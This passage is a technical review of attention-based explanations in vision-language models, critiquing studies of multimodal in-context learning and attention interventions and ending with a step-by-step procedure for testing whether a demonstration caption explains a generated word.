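Half the queries ask for the colour and half for the shape, so a model that always names the odd colour would score 50%. Demonstrations help in both versions, but much more in the text version. The gap is smallest for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, partly because it did worse on text than the 7-billion-parameter one.

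Wang and Li sorted the wrong answers into two types. In one, the model names a shape when it should name a colour, or the reverse. In the other, it chooses the right attribute but the wrong value, for instance "square" instead of "star". Both types were more common with images.

They then divided each demonstration's image into the object that justifies the label, the object that is odd in the other attribute, and everything else, and measured attention from the label to each part. Attention was diffuse in early layers, peaked on the correct object in middle layers, and spread out again in late layers. This happened whether or not the model went on to answer the query correctly.

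Attention from the last token of the query to the demonstrations' labels and to the objects that justify those labels was almost zero in the middle layers and rose only in the late layers. This rise was stronger for prompts that the model answered correctly.

The pattern also appeared on 50 questions from MM-Vet, a more realistic benchmark. Wang and Li marked the relevant regions for these questions by hand. In Gemma-3-12B, the labels' attention to those regions was about 0.02 to 0.05 in layers 11 to 23, compared with 0.003 to 0.006 for other regions. From layer 30 on, the relevant regions received less attention than the others. The last token's attention to the demonstrations' evidence was around 0.0001 in layers 10 to 20 and rose to around 0.001 from layer 29.

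Wang and Li conclude that the models construct the task mapping in the middle layers but fail to transfer it to the query, because the query attends to the demonstrations only after the mapping has degraded. The attention weights alone do not establish either the construction or the failed transfer.

When the label is "gray", the model can attend to the grey object just by matching the word to the picture. It could attend in the same way if an ordinary caption mentioned a grey star. To infer the rule, the model must also use the fact that grey is the minority colour, and the attention weights don't show whether it does.

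Reading the labels in late layers isn't necessarily a failure either. The text classifiers described earlier also read their label words mainly in deep layers, and they did the task. Even after a label's attention moves elsewhere, its hidden state can keep the information it gathered earlier. One could test whether the mapping has degraded by training a small classifier to read "colour" or "shape" from the labels' late hidden states, then checking that it works on label words it hadn't seen in training. Running the same attention measurements on the text puzzles would show whether late reading is specific to images.

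### Flattening attention to the images

To test for causation, Wang and Li replaced the attention over image tokens with a uniform distribution and reran the odd-one-out task with four demonstrations.

| Accuracy (%) | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 69.09 | 78.45 | 72.93 | 78.62 |
| Flattened | 45.44 | 52.19 | 50.56 | 0.0 |

They interpret the collapse as proof that precise attention to visual evidence in the middle layers is causally necessary for the gains from demonstrations. But they say only that the change covered "image tokens", without limiting it to the middle layers or to the demonstration images. If it also covered the query image, the model lost much of its access to the puzzle it had to solve, and accuracy would fall even if the demonstrations had worked perfectly.

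The scores near 50% fit two different failures. A model that correctly identifies the colours in the query image but has lost the rule could always name the minority colour. A model that answers with a colour because the demonstrations do, but can't tell which colour is in the minority, could pick at random between the two in the image. Either model would be right about half the time.

The score of 0.0 for Gemma-3-27B fits neither. Guessing would score higher, so the change probably prevented the model from producing usable answers. Other coarse changes to attention have had similar effects. When Chen, Liu and colleagues blocked half the heads from attending to text tokens, the output became unstable and incoherent. Moving attention away from sink tokens in every head of LLaVA-1.5-7B also reduced scores to zero.

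The baseline has a further problem. The unaltered score for Qwen2.5-VL-7B is 69.09% here but 63.6% in the comparison with text. The lower score comes from a set of 2,000 puzzles, half of which served as queries. The higher score matches the model's score on another set that Wang and Li generated in TrueMICL's format, with 290 test queries and retrieved demonstrations. But the zero-shot scores printed beside the flattened scores come from the 2,000-puzzle set. So when Wang and Li write that accuracy fell to near or below the zero-shot level, they are comparing scores on different puzzles, and they don't explain the switch.

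A more specific test would flatten only the attention from each demonstration's label to its own image, in the middle layers, and leave the query image alone. The same change in late layers would be a control. If Wang and Li are right, the middle-layer change should make the model name the wrong attribute more often without affecting its ability to find the odd object.

### Guiding the query's attention

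Wang and Li also tried to repair the supposed failure. Their method, Mapping-Guided Inference, finds the layer where the labels' attention to their own images is most concentrated. It measures concentration by entropy,

$$H(p)=-\sum_j p_j\log p_j$$

where $p_j$ is the share of image token *j*, and picks the layer with the lowest total. It then selects the image tokens that received more than 1.5 times the average attention in that layer. In later layers, it multiplies the query's attention to these tokens by a factor λ, set to 2 for the puzzles, and rescales the weights.

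Across four models and four datasets, the gains ranged from 0 to 1.1 points. On the odd-one-out task, Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 69.09% to 70.17%, while the 32-billion-parameter version's score didn't change. The smaller model's baseline had a standard deviation of 0.81 over three seeds, so its gain is not much larger than the variation between runs.

The tuning experiments add to the doubt. Setting λ = 1 leaves the weights unchanged and should reproduce the baseline, but accuracy was 68.28%. Accuracy was also 68.28% with the settings Wang and Li recommend for this model and task (λ = 2, starting at layer 16), compared with 70.17% in the main results.

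Even if the gain is real, it closes little of the 24.8-point gap between text and images in the first experiment. The result is consistent with failed transfer being a small part of the problem, but also with the method being a poor remedy for it.

### What other attention methods show

Two other methods, DARA and CAMA, produce larger gains by changing attention. A gain shows that a model's answers respond to the change, but not that the original errors came from a lack of the attention the method adds.

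Chen, Liu and colleagues developed DARA (Dynamic Attention Reallocation) alongside TrueMICL. DARA multiplies the attention scores of each image's tokens by a learned factor before the softmax. Each image has its own factor in every head of the first layer, so four demonstration images and a query image need 5 × 32 = 160 factors if that layer has 32 heads. The factors start at 1, and the researchers train them on a small set of examples from the task while the rest of the model stays frozen.

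With DARA, the share of attention on image tokens rose from 28% to 46.7%. Average accuracy on TrueMICL rose from 77.7% to 83.0% for Qwen2-VL, from 42.0% to 48.7% for Idefics3, and from 44.6% to 52.8% for Phi-3.5-Vision. The natural explanation is that the models had been neglecting the images, though the experiment does not rule out others.

Training gives the model information about the task that the prompt alone doesn't contain. Some of this information carries over between tasks, since factors trained on one task usually helped on the others, by up to 4.7 points. LoRA, a general training method that adds small trainable matrices to a model's weights, gained far more. With millions of parameters, it raised Qwen2-VL's score on the operator task from 67.3% to 93.3%, and adding DARA brought the score to 94.7%. When Chen, Liu and colleagues restricted LoRA to roughly as many parameters as DARA,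 DARA did better on average. DARA is therefore efficient, but its efficiency alone doesn't identify what was originally wrong.

A factor above 1 can also reduce attention to a token, although Chen, Liu and colleagues interpret it as increasing attention. With a factor of 1.3, a score of 2 becomes 2.6, which multiplies the token's weight by 1.82 before the softmax rescales the row. A score of −2 becomes −2.6, which multiplies the weight by 0.55. The factor therefore sharpens the differences between image tokens and changes their total attention, and either effect might help.

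Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Make LVLMs Focus*, developed CAMA (Context-Aware Modulated Attention), which needs no training, after comparing attention in successful and failed prompts. They gave the same three-shot prompts to LLaVA-NeXT-7B and Idefics2-8B, and kept 5,000 that only one of the models answered correctly. Each prompt therefore counted as one success and one failure, which controls well for difficulty. In layers 2 to 4, the most attended parts of the demonstration images overlapped more with the relevant objects in the successes than in the failures. In a related test where only one of the three demonstrations was relevant, that demonstration contributed more to successful answers from about layer 10 to layer 20.

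CAMA is designed to reproduce both patterns. In layers 2 and 3, it raises the attention scores of image tokens that seem relevant to the demonstration's text. In every second layer from 7 to 19, it selects the heads that attend most to the demonstrations and raises each demonstration's scores there according to its similarity to the query. With eight shots, accuracy rose by an average of 2.96 points across four models and seven benchmarks. The researchers also tested captioning on COCO and averaged the results across the four models.

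| Method | CIDEr on COCO |
|---|---|
| No change | 112.46 |
| An added instruction to study the examples | 114.36 |
| Contrastive decoding, which corrects the output using a run with blank demonstration images | 114.97 |
| SoFA, which lets tokens attend to later ones in some layers | 115.89 |
| CAMA | 116.72 |

An added instruction achieved nearly half of CAMA's gain. SoFA, which aims to reduce position bias and doesn't look for relevant objects or demonstrations, achieved four fifths. If methods built on different diagnoses all help, the gain from any one of them is weak evidence for its diagnosis.

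CAMA's formula raises a similar doubt about relevance. In the later layers, the amount it adds to the scores of demonstration *i* out of *n* is

$$\frac{n-i+1}{n}\cdot\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

where $s_i$ is the cosine similarity between the demonstration and the query. Suppose four of eight demonstrations have a similarity of 0.9 and the other four 0.5. Leaving out the position factor on the left, CAMA adds 0.15 to the scores of the similar ones and 0.10 to the others. Before rescaling, this raises their weights by 16% and 11%, so the less relevant demonstrations get nearly the same boost. The position factor varies eightfold, yet removing it from this stage cost only 0.1 to 0.9 points, compared with 1.4 to 2.2 for removing the whole stage. Much of the benefit could therefore come from a general boost to the demonstrations.

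*CAMA* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presented an earlier version of the method under the same name, with a different formula. It took similarities from CLIP, rescaled them so that the least similar demonstration had a value of 0, and added a multiple of their logarithm to the attention scores. A constant of 0.000001 prevents the logarithm of zero. With a multiplier of 0.7, one of the settings tested, the least similar demonstration's score falls by 9.7 and its weight shrinks by a factor of about 16,000. This nearly removes the demonstration, whereas the later version slightly boosts every demonstration. On the six benchmarks the two versions share, the earlier one gained 2.5 points on average and the later one 3.1.

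A stricter test would use the diagnosis to predict which answers should improve. If weak attention to the relevant object causes errors, strengthening it should mostly correct answers to prompts where it was weak, and strengthening attention to an equal number of random image tokens should correct far fewer answers.

Researchers can also ask the model to state the rule behind the demonstrations. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal In-Context Learning with Explicit Rule Induction*, trained models to do this and found that correct rules led to stronger and more stable performance. Researchers can check a stated rule against the demonstrations, which they can't do with an attention map. To test whether the answer depends on the rule, they could replace it with a different one before the model answers and see whether the answer changes to match.

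## When an attention measurement explains an output

Take again the caption "A red bus in a harbour", from a model that puts its largest attention weight on "harbour" in the boats' caption just before writing the word. To say that the boats' caption explains the word, we need four premises:

1. The measurement gives the attention weights correctly.
2. A larger weight means that more information moved.
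3. The model used the information that moved.
4. Using it caused this word, so that without it the model would have written something else.

Software can read attention weights exactly, so objections to the first premise concern which rows, heads and layers the researcher chose. It is easy to choose the wrong row. Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi (2026) found in *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time* that attention at each step reflects both the word the model has just written and the word it predicts next. In LLaVA-OneVision-7B, attention to a photograph of a strawberry was high when the model produced "strawberry" and still high one step later, when it produced a full stop. Researchers can best answer such objections by choosing the row in advance and checking that the result holds for other reasonable choices.

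Attention weights don't measure what the value vectors contain, which is the objection to the second premise. But researchers can read the value vectors as easily as the weights, so they can measure the size of the weighted vectors that attention moves.

The third premise can fail because later layers may cancel or not use what attention brings in. Gradients help because they account for those layers.

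The fourth premise is the hardest to defend. In the case of the bus on a quay, the model would still write "harbour" if the caption were deleted, even if it had used the caption. The premise may be too strong, since a model may normally use one source even though another could replace it. Testing this weaker claim requires changing what a source contains as well as removing it.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

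Researchers first debated these premises for text classifiers. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied recurrent networks with one attention layer. The attention weights correlated only weakly with gradients and with the effect of leaving a word out. For most texts, Jain and Wallace could also find a very different set of weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. They argued that the original weights can't be the reason for a prediction if incompatible weights lead to the same one.

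In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set attention weights to zero and checked whether the classifier's decision changed. Words with large weights mattered more on average, but there were many exceptions. They often had to remove many of the highest-weighted words before the decision changed, and usually had to remove fewer when they used gradients to help rank the words.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. Jain and Wallace had altered the weights separately for each text, in a network whose other parts were trained to work with the original weights. A fairer comparison would use a network trained to produce different weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained such networks and found that the result depended on the dataset. They also gave both sets of weights to a simpler network that processed each word in isolation. The original weights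 helped this network more than the alternatives did, so they did contain information about the task.

Part of the disagreement was about what "explanation" means. A plausible explanation convinces a person, while a faithful one reflects what caused the output. An attention map that highlights the bus when the model writes "bus" is plausible, but it is unfaithful if the model took the word from a retrieved caption. Comparing the map with a human outline of the object tests plausibility, but testing faithfulness requires changing something and observing the output.

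### A large weight on a short vector

Suppose the position that produces "harbour" attends to only two tokens, a full stop and the word "harbour" in the boats' caption.

| Token | Weight | Value vector | Weight × vector | Length of the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 0.8 | (0, 0.5) | (0, 0.4) | 0.4 |
| "harbour" | 0.2 | (4, 3) | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.0 |

The full stop gets four times the weight but contributes less than half as much to the output. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) therefore measured the length of each token's value vector after multiplying it by the attention weight and the head's part of the output matrix. By that measure, the full stop's share falls from 80% to 29%. They found that separator tokens and punctuation in BERT, a text encoder, often had large weights but short vectors.

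Lengths don't show whether vectors cancel. Suppose the residual connection adds the position's own vector, (2, −1). The sum of the three vectors is (2.8, 0), so everything the full stop added to the second entry has gone. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022) designed a measure called ALTI that takes this into account, in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*. For a sum *y* and a part $T_j$ that comes from token *j*, the contribution is

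$$c_j=\frac{\max\big(0,\ \|y\|_1-\|y-T_j\|_1\big)}{\sum_k \max\big(0,\ \|y\|_1-\|y-T_k\|_1\big)}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. A part counts for more the closer it is to the sum. If we ignore the layer's normalization step, which ALTI includes, the numerators in the example are

- full stop: 2.8 − 3.2 is negative, so 0
- "harbour": 2.8 − 2.6 = 0.2
- the position's own vector: 2.8 − 1.8 = 1.0

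so the shares are 0, 17% and 83%. ALTI then multiplies the matrices of these shares through the layers, as rollout does with attention weights. The 83% is calculated from the vectors, whereas standard rollout would assume 50%.

Neither correction covers the feed-forward blocks. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, estimated how much these blocks contribute. They applied the model's final output step to the hidden states of intermediate layers and recorded the margin, meaning the correct answer's score minus that of its best rival. At the layer where image information had its peak effect, feed-forward blocks supplied 82.1% of the growth in the margin in LLaVA-1.5-7B, 68.2% in Qwen2-VL-7B and 47.6% in PaliGemma-3B. (The paper's introduction gives a narrower range, about 70 to 82%.)

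Attention can still matter despite these shares, because a feed-forward block can only work on what is already at its position. A large contribution may also be unnecessary. When Mann and colleagues skipped the feed-forward block in layer 25 of Qwen2-VL, accuracy on 100 questions rose from 55% to 60%.

Length-based measures for a single layer also miss information that tokens have already exchanged. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) replaced a photograph with random noise but inserted the hidden states that the question's words had when the model saw the real photograph. Qwen3-VL-4B still answered 82 to 96% of questions about natural photographs correctly, depending on the task. Those hidden states already contained what the model needed from the image, so a model can use an image indirectly by attending to text tokens.

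### What happens when researchers block attention

When researchers block some of the attention weights in a row, the softmax scales up the rest so that they add up to 1, which can hide part of the effect.

Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues (2026), in *WISH*, a method for explaining single words of an output, derived an estimate that includes this rescaling. Let $A_j$ be the weight on token *j*, $G_j$ the gradient of the word's score with respect to that weight, and $\bar G=\sum_k A_kG_k$. If *R* is the set of blocked tokens, every other weight grows by a factor of $1/(1-\sum_{j\in R}A_j)$, and the estimated drop in the word's score is

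$$\Delta(R)\approx\frac{\sum_{j\in R}A_j\,(G_j-\bar G)}{1-\sum_{j\in R}A_j}$$

For example, suppose a head gives the query image a weight of 0.30 and the boats' caption 0.40, both with a gradient of 2 for "harbour". The remaining 0.30 goes to tokens with a gradient of zero. The image contributes 0.30 × 2 = 0.60 to the word's score. Blocking the image removes that 0.60 but raises the caption's weight from 0.40 to 0.57, which adds 0.34, so the score falls by only 0.26. The increase in the caption's weight offsets more than half the loss before any later layer has run.

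Wahba and colleagues use the estimate to choose which heads to include in a map. For the word "sheep" in one LLaVA-1.5 caption, they kept 71 of 1,024 heads. Across six models, blocking the selected heads affected the predicted word more than blocking heads chosen by five other criteria.

They also found that the map for an article such as "a" often highlights the object that the caption names next. This partly answers the objection that VCAR can only concern an uninformative first word because it uses attention just before the caption starts. The model may already be using the part of the image that the noun will describe.

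In *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2025) blocked attention to trace how a photograph affects an answer. They tested four LLaVA models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on six kinds of question, about 920 of each, and analysed only the questions that the model had answered correctly. They blocked attention between two groups of positions in nine neighbouring layers at a time and measured the relative change in the answer's probability.

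In LLaVA-1.5-13B, blocking attention from the question's words to the image lowered that probability by about 60% on average in the first few layers. Around layer 10, it dropped again, by about 21% in four of the six kinds of question. The first drop came mostly from blocking parts of the image outside the objects the question was about, and the second mostly from blocking the objects themselves. Blocking attention from the last position to the question lowered the probability by up to about 30% in the middle layers, while blocking it from the last position to the image had little effect in most tasks. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues conclude that visual information first moves into the question's words and reaches the last position from there.

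A 30% relative drop in a word's probability doesn't necessarily change the answer. If the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.63, the word is still the most likely.

Blocking the last position from attending to itself also had a negligible effect on LLaVA's answers. This matters for VCAR because its numerator measures how removing the image changes the attention from the last prompt tokens to themselves and each other. That change could still indicate the image's influence in OpenFlamingo or IDEFICS, but someone would have to show that it predicts what the models write.

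### Two routes that back each other up

Salazar and colleagues found a reason to doubt conclusions from blocking alone. They compared a direct route, in which the last position attends to the image tokens, with a text route, in which visual information first passes to the question's words. Their main model was Qwen3-VL-4B, and the tasks were naming an object, stating the relation between two objects, and locating an object in the picture.

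Besides blocking each route, the researchers used patching, which replaces hidden states in one run with those from another. They paired two images with different correct answers to the same question. While the model processed the first image, they replaced the hidden states of the question's words with those from the run on the second image. If the answer changed to fit the second image, the model was relying on the text route. The table gives results for natural photographs.

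| Task | Answer follows the image (patching) | Answer follows the text states (patching) | Accuracy change: last position can't see image | Accuracy change: text can't see image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name an object | 96.7% | 3.3% | +1.4 | −2.7 |
| Relate two objects | 8.6% | 91.4% | −1.5 | −34.9 |
| Locate an object | 10.1% | 89.9% | +3.6 | −18.3 |

Patching shows that the model almost always follows the image tokens when naming objects. But when Salazar and colleagues blocked the last position from attending to those tokens in every layer, accuracy didn't fall, because the text route had taken over. If they had used only blocking, they would have concluded that the direct route from the image tokens did nothing.

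Patching is limited too, because it makes two sources conflict and shows only which one the output follows. In an ordinary run the sources agree, and the one the output did not follow under patching may still contribute to the answer. The patching result for natural object naming also comes from only 61 pairs.

When the prompt listed the possible answers, object naming relied much more on the text route, although accuracy stayed about the same. Demonstration captions also give the model likely words, so they might have a similar effect.

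This finding may explain why earlier blocking studies disagreed about whether visual information goes through text. It also applies to copied phrases. If the model still writes "harbour" when the boats' caption is blocked, it may be using the query image instead, or another token may already hold the word. In either case, the caption could still have contributed to the original run.

### A task with a known source

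A measure is easier to judge on outputs whose source is known. Gupta and colleagues built a task with such outputs by pairing a photograph of a fruit with an unrelated arithmetic puzzle in text. The model had to name the fruit, which it could identify only from the photograph, and then solve the puzzle. They tested two sizes each of LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2.5-VL.

Attention to the photograph peaked when the model named the fruit, and attention to the puzzle peaked when it gave the number. When the instruction reversed the order of the two tasks, the order of the peaks reversed too. The researchers then blocked attention to the photograph at different moments. The table shows how often, in per cent, the model named the right fruit.

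| Blocking | LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B | LLaVA-OneVision 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 3B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1 | 64.9 | 64.8 | 65.3 |
| At the fruit's name, current position only | 6.4 | 33.4 | 36.1 | 46.7 |
| At the fruit's name, all positions after the image | 31.1 | 15.0 | 37.3 | 28.5 |
| During "The fruit in the image is" | 69.1 | 70.9 | 65.5 | 69.5 |

Blocking attention to the image lowered accuracy when applied at the fruit's name but not at the words before it, which supports the attention measurement. In both 7-billion-parameter models, accuracy fell further when no position after the image could attend to it. If only the current position is blocked, it can still get visual information indirectly by attending to earlier text positions that attended to the image.

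Blocking also produced new behaviour. The smallest model took words from the arithmetic puzzle in 50 to 60% of its responses, and wrote that the fruit was "money". So a caption that copies a demonstration after researchers remove the query image doesn't show that the model was copying when it had the image.

Raw attention failed this test for the opening token of the prompt, which received about 0.3 of the attention in an example from LLaVA-OneVision-7B. When Gupta and colleagues blocked that token throughout, fruit accuracy rose from 64.9% to 71.1%. They recommend subtracting each group's average attention across all steps and samples, which removes such constant peaks. This makes changes easier to see, but a source that contributes equally at every step would also drop to zero. The earlier collapse of LLaVA-1.5 also suggests that the opening token is indispensable in some models.

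A second check is to strengthen attention and see how the output changes. On a task about conflicts between a picture and its description, LLaVA-OneVision-7B got both parts right 21.3% of the time. Increasing attention to whichever source a phrase needed, image or text, at the start of that phrase raised the score to 49.8%. Increasing attention to the image throughout lowered it to 8.6%.

### Attention and whether an answer is right

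Mann and colleagues found almost no correlation between how sharp a model's attention map was and whether its answer was correct, although people sometimes take a sharp map as a sign that an answer is trustworthy. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B, they measured how spread out the attention was over the image and how many separate areas it covered. Across 3,090 samples, the correlations with correctness were −0.012 and 0.001. A classifier trained on eleven attention features was right 52 to 55% of the time, barely better than guessing.

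Other internal signals did better on POPE, the test of whether an object is in a photograph. The table gives the AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

| Signal | LLaVA-1.5-7B | PaliGemma-3B | Qwen2-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of the attention map | 0.503 | 0.505 | 0.501 |
| Classifier on one hidden state | 0.956 | 0.738 | 0.971 |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.782 | 0.808 | 0.793 |

A more detailed classifier that used attention from all 32 layers of LLaVA reached 0.725, so attention contains some information about correctness. The evidence that reliability depends on a small circuit is weaker. Disabling five selected neurons in LLaVA lowered accuracy by 2 points on 200 questions, or four answers, and disabling ten selected neurons in each of the other two models changed little.

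Masking the 30% of image patches that received the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 points for LLaVA and 11.3 for PaliGemma. The models therefore depended on the patches they attended to, even though the shape of the attention map didn't predict success.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, report a similar separation in the LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL families. They used questions for which people had marked the relevant part of the photograph. Deeper layers attended more to the marked part than to the rest of the image, even when the model answered incorrectly. Accuracy improved when the researchers highlighted the areas these layers attended to and showed the model the altered photograph.

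Liu, Chen and colleagues say the models perceive the evidence but fail to use it. Attention alone can't establish that a model has recognised what is in an image, because the model may attend to a sign and still misread it.

Correctness is also separate from faithfulness. If a model misreads a sign and answers accordingly, a map that highlights the sign faithfully explains a wrong answer. Neither of these studies therefore refutes attention as an explanation, but both count against using it as a measure of how much to trust an answer.

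In *SPD-Faith Bench*, Lv, Feng and colleagues (2026) found the same mismatch when models had to explain how two nearly identical photographs differed. In some failures, the models attended to the changed area but described the change wrongly. In others, they never attended to that area.

### Deleting what the model attended to

*AnswerMap* (2026) compares attention with other ways of showing which part of an image an answer came from. Its own method cuts the image into eight rows and eight columns, shows the model each strip alone and asks whether it contains the object in question. Multiplying each row's "yes" probability by each column's gives a map of 64 cells.

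The first test asks the model to point at the object and checks whether the map is high there. The second, deletion, greys out the eight highest-scoring cells and counts how many correct answers change. It uses questions from TextVQA (about writing in photographs) and GQA (about objects and their relations). These are the results for Qwen3-VL-4B.

| Map | AUC at the model's own point | Answers changed, TextVQA | Answers changed, GQA |
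|---|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap | 0.824 | 53.4% | 22.4% |
| Occlusion, greying out one cell at a time | 0.649 | 48.8% | 18.2% |
| Relevance from gradients and attention | 0.656 | 36.8% | 17.1% |
| Attention, best layer | 0.380 | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| Attention rollout | 0.457 | 9.5% | 3.4% |
| Random | 0.486 | 8.2% | 4.5% |

*AnswerMap*'s conclusion that attention fails both tests is slightly too strong, because on TextVQA deleting the attended cells changed more than twice as many answers as deleting random ones. The result also depends on the model. In Qwen3-VL-8B, attention's AUC was 0.634, the best of the alternatives to AnswerMap. The paper attributes the smaller model's poor result to sinks, and a map that excluded them might do better.

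AnswerMap shows which strips are enough for the model to recognise an object. It doesn't trace what happened inside the model as it generated the original answer.

In some models trained to look at particular image regions, attention is a much better indicator of what affects the output. In *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026), masking the regions that the model's visual grounder attended to lowered accuracy from 83.8% to 36.5%, while masking random regions lowered it only to 77.7%. *NAS-PO* (2026) removed either the most or the least attended 15% of patches and measured the difference in how often answers changed. The difference was 0.31 after training that acts on visual attention, compared with 0.13 after GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method. The faithfulness of attention may therefore depend on how a model was trained, so a result for one model can't be assumed to hold for others.

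Whether an attention measurement explains an output may also vary between inputs. According to *AnswerMap*, Song and colleagues' 2026 paper *Visual attention faithfulness in vision-language models is heterogeneous* found that often no single attended region is necessary. We would expect this when several regions, or the image and the text, can each supply the answer.

### From one photograph to a prompt with demonstrations

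The blocking experiments of Zhang, Yadav and colleagues, Salazar and colleagues, and Gupta and colleagues all used one image per prompt. So did Mann and colleagues, Liu, Chen and colleagues, and the tests in *AnswerMap*. Lv and colleagues used two images, but neither was a demonstration. Most of the answers were a word or a short phrase.

Captions have been tested less, though Wahba and colleagues include them, again with single photographs. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) removed the attention heads that contributed most to vision and found that captions got worse with 10 heads removed and became generic with 50. Showing that these heads matter more than others would require comparing them with random heads from the same layers. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) makes this comparison on 400 questions, with 20 random sets. For heads selected by attention from the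 question, the whole effect came from hiding the image from the question and answer options, while hiding it from the last position alone had almost no effect.

That route may be much narrower in a captioning prompt. In the single-image tests of LLaVA, a whole question follows the image, and its tokens can carry information from the image. In the bus prompt, only "Output" and the colon come between the query image and the caption. The demonstrations' captions come before the query image, so they can't contain information from it. The direct route may therefore matter more here than in the LLaVA experiments, at least until the model has written a few words that can carry visual information.

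Demonstrations also add rival sources, which makes it more likely that one source will replace another when researchers block it.

Low attention to the demonstration photographs may not be a fault. *Taming Visual Neglect* (2026), which studies demonstrations, grouped tasks by how much information the images added to the text. Forcing the model to attend to the images lowered performance when they added little, but attending to them helped when they added a lot.

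### How to check a claim about a caption

The following procedure tests the claim that the boats' caption explains the word "harbour". It assumes a model with one shared sequence.

1. Name the measure before looking at the result. Use the row of the position that predicts "harbour", and state the layers, the heads, and whether the figure is a sum or a mean. Give the weights together with a measure that includes the value vectors.

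2. Control for length and position. Report each source's total attention and its attention per token. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) makes the second comparison for regions of a picture by dividing each region's share of attention by its size. Then move the boats' demonstration to another place in the prompt, keeping the number of tokens the same, and check whether the result holds.

3. Separate the sinks. Zhang, Martin and colleagues count an image token as a sink if it gets more than 100 times an even share of attention and lies outside the object in question. In a prompt of 1,749 tokens, a hundred times an even share is a weight of about 0.057. Check the value vectors before excluding a token, because some sinks carry content.

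4. Change the caption and block it. First replace "harbour" in the demonstration with "station", keep the words the model has already written, and compare the probabilities of the two words. Then restore the caption and block attention to it from every later position, so that no other token can pass it on. Repeat both changes on words elsewhere in the prompt that should have no effect. The table shows how to interpret the results.

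| Swapping in "station" | Blocking the caption | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Model writes "station" | "harbour" disappears | The model used the caption, and nothing else was enough to replace it |
| Model writes "station" | "harbour" stays | The caption can determine the word, but another source can replace it |
| "harbour" stays | "harbour" disappears | The model needs these tokens, perhaps for stability or for other content |
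| "harbour" stays | "harbour" stays | The weight alone doesn't support the claim |

5. Test the measure where the right source is known. Put an invented name in a demonstration's caption and ask for that name, so that only the text can supply it. In other prompts, ask for the colour of an object in the query image that no caption mentions. Count how often the measure ranks the right source first, separately for the two kinds of prompt. A measure that always favours text would score 100% on the first kind and 0% on the second, and an average of 50% would hide the bias. If the measure passes both, it has earned some trust on ordinary captions, where more than one source can supply the same word.
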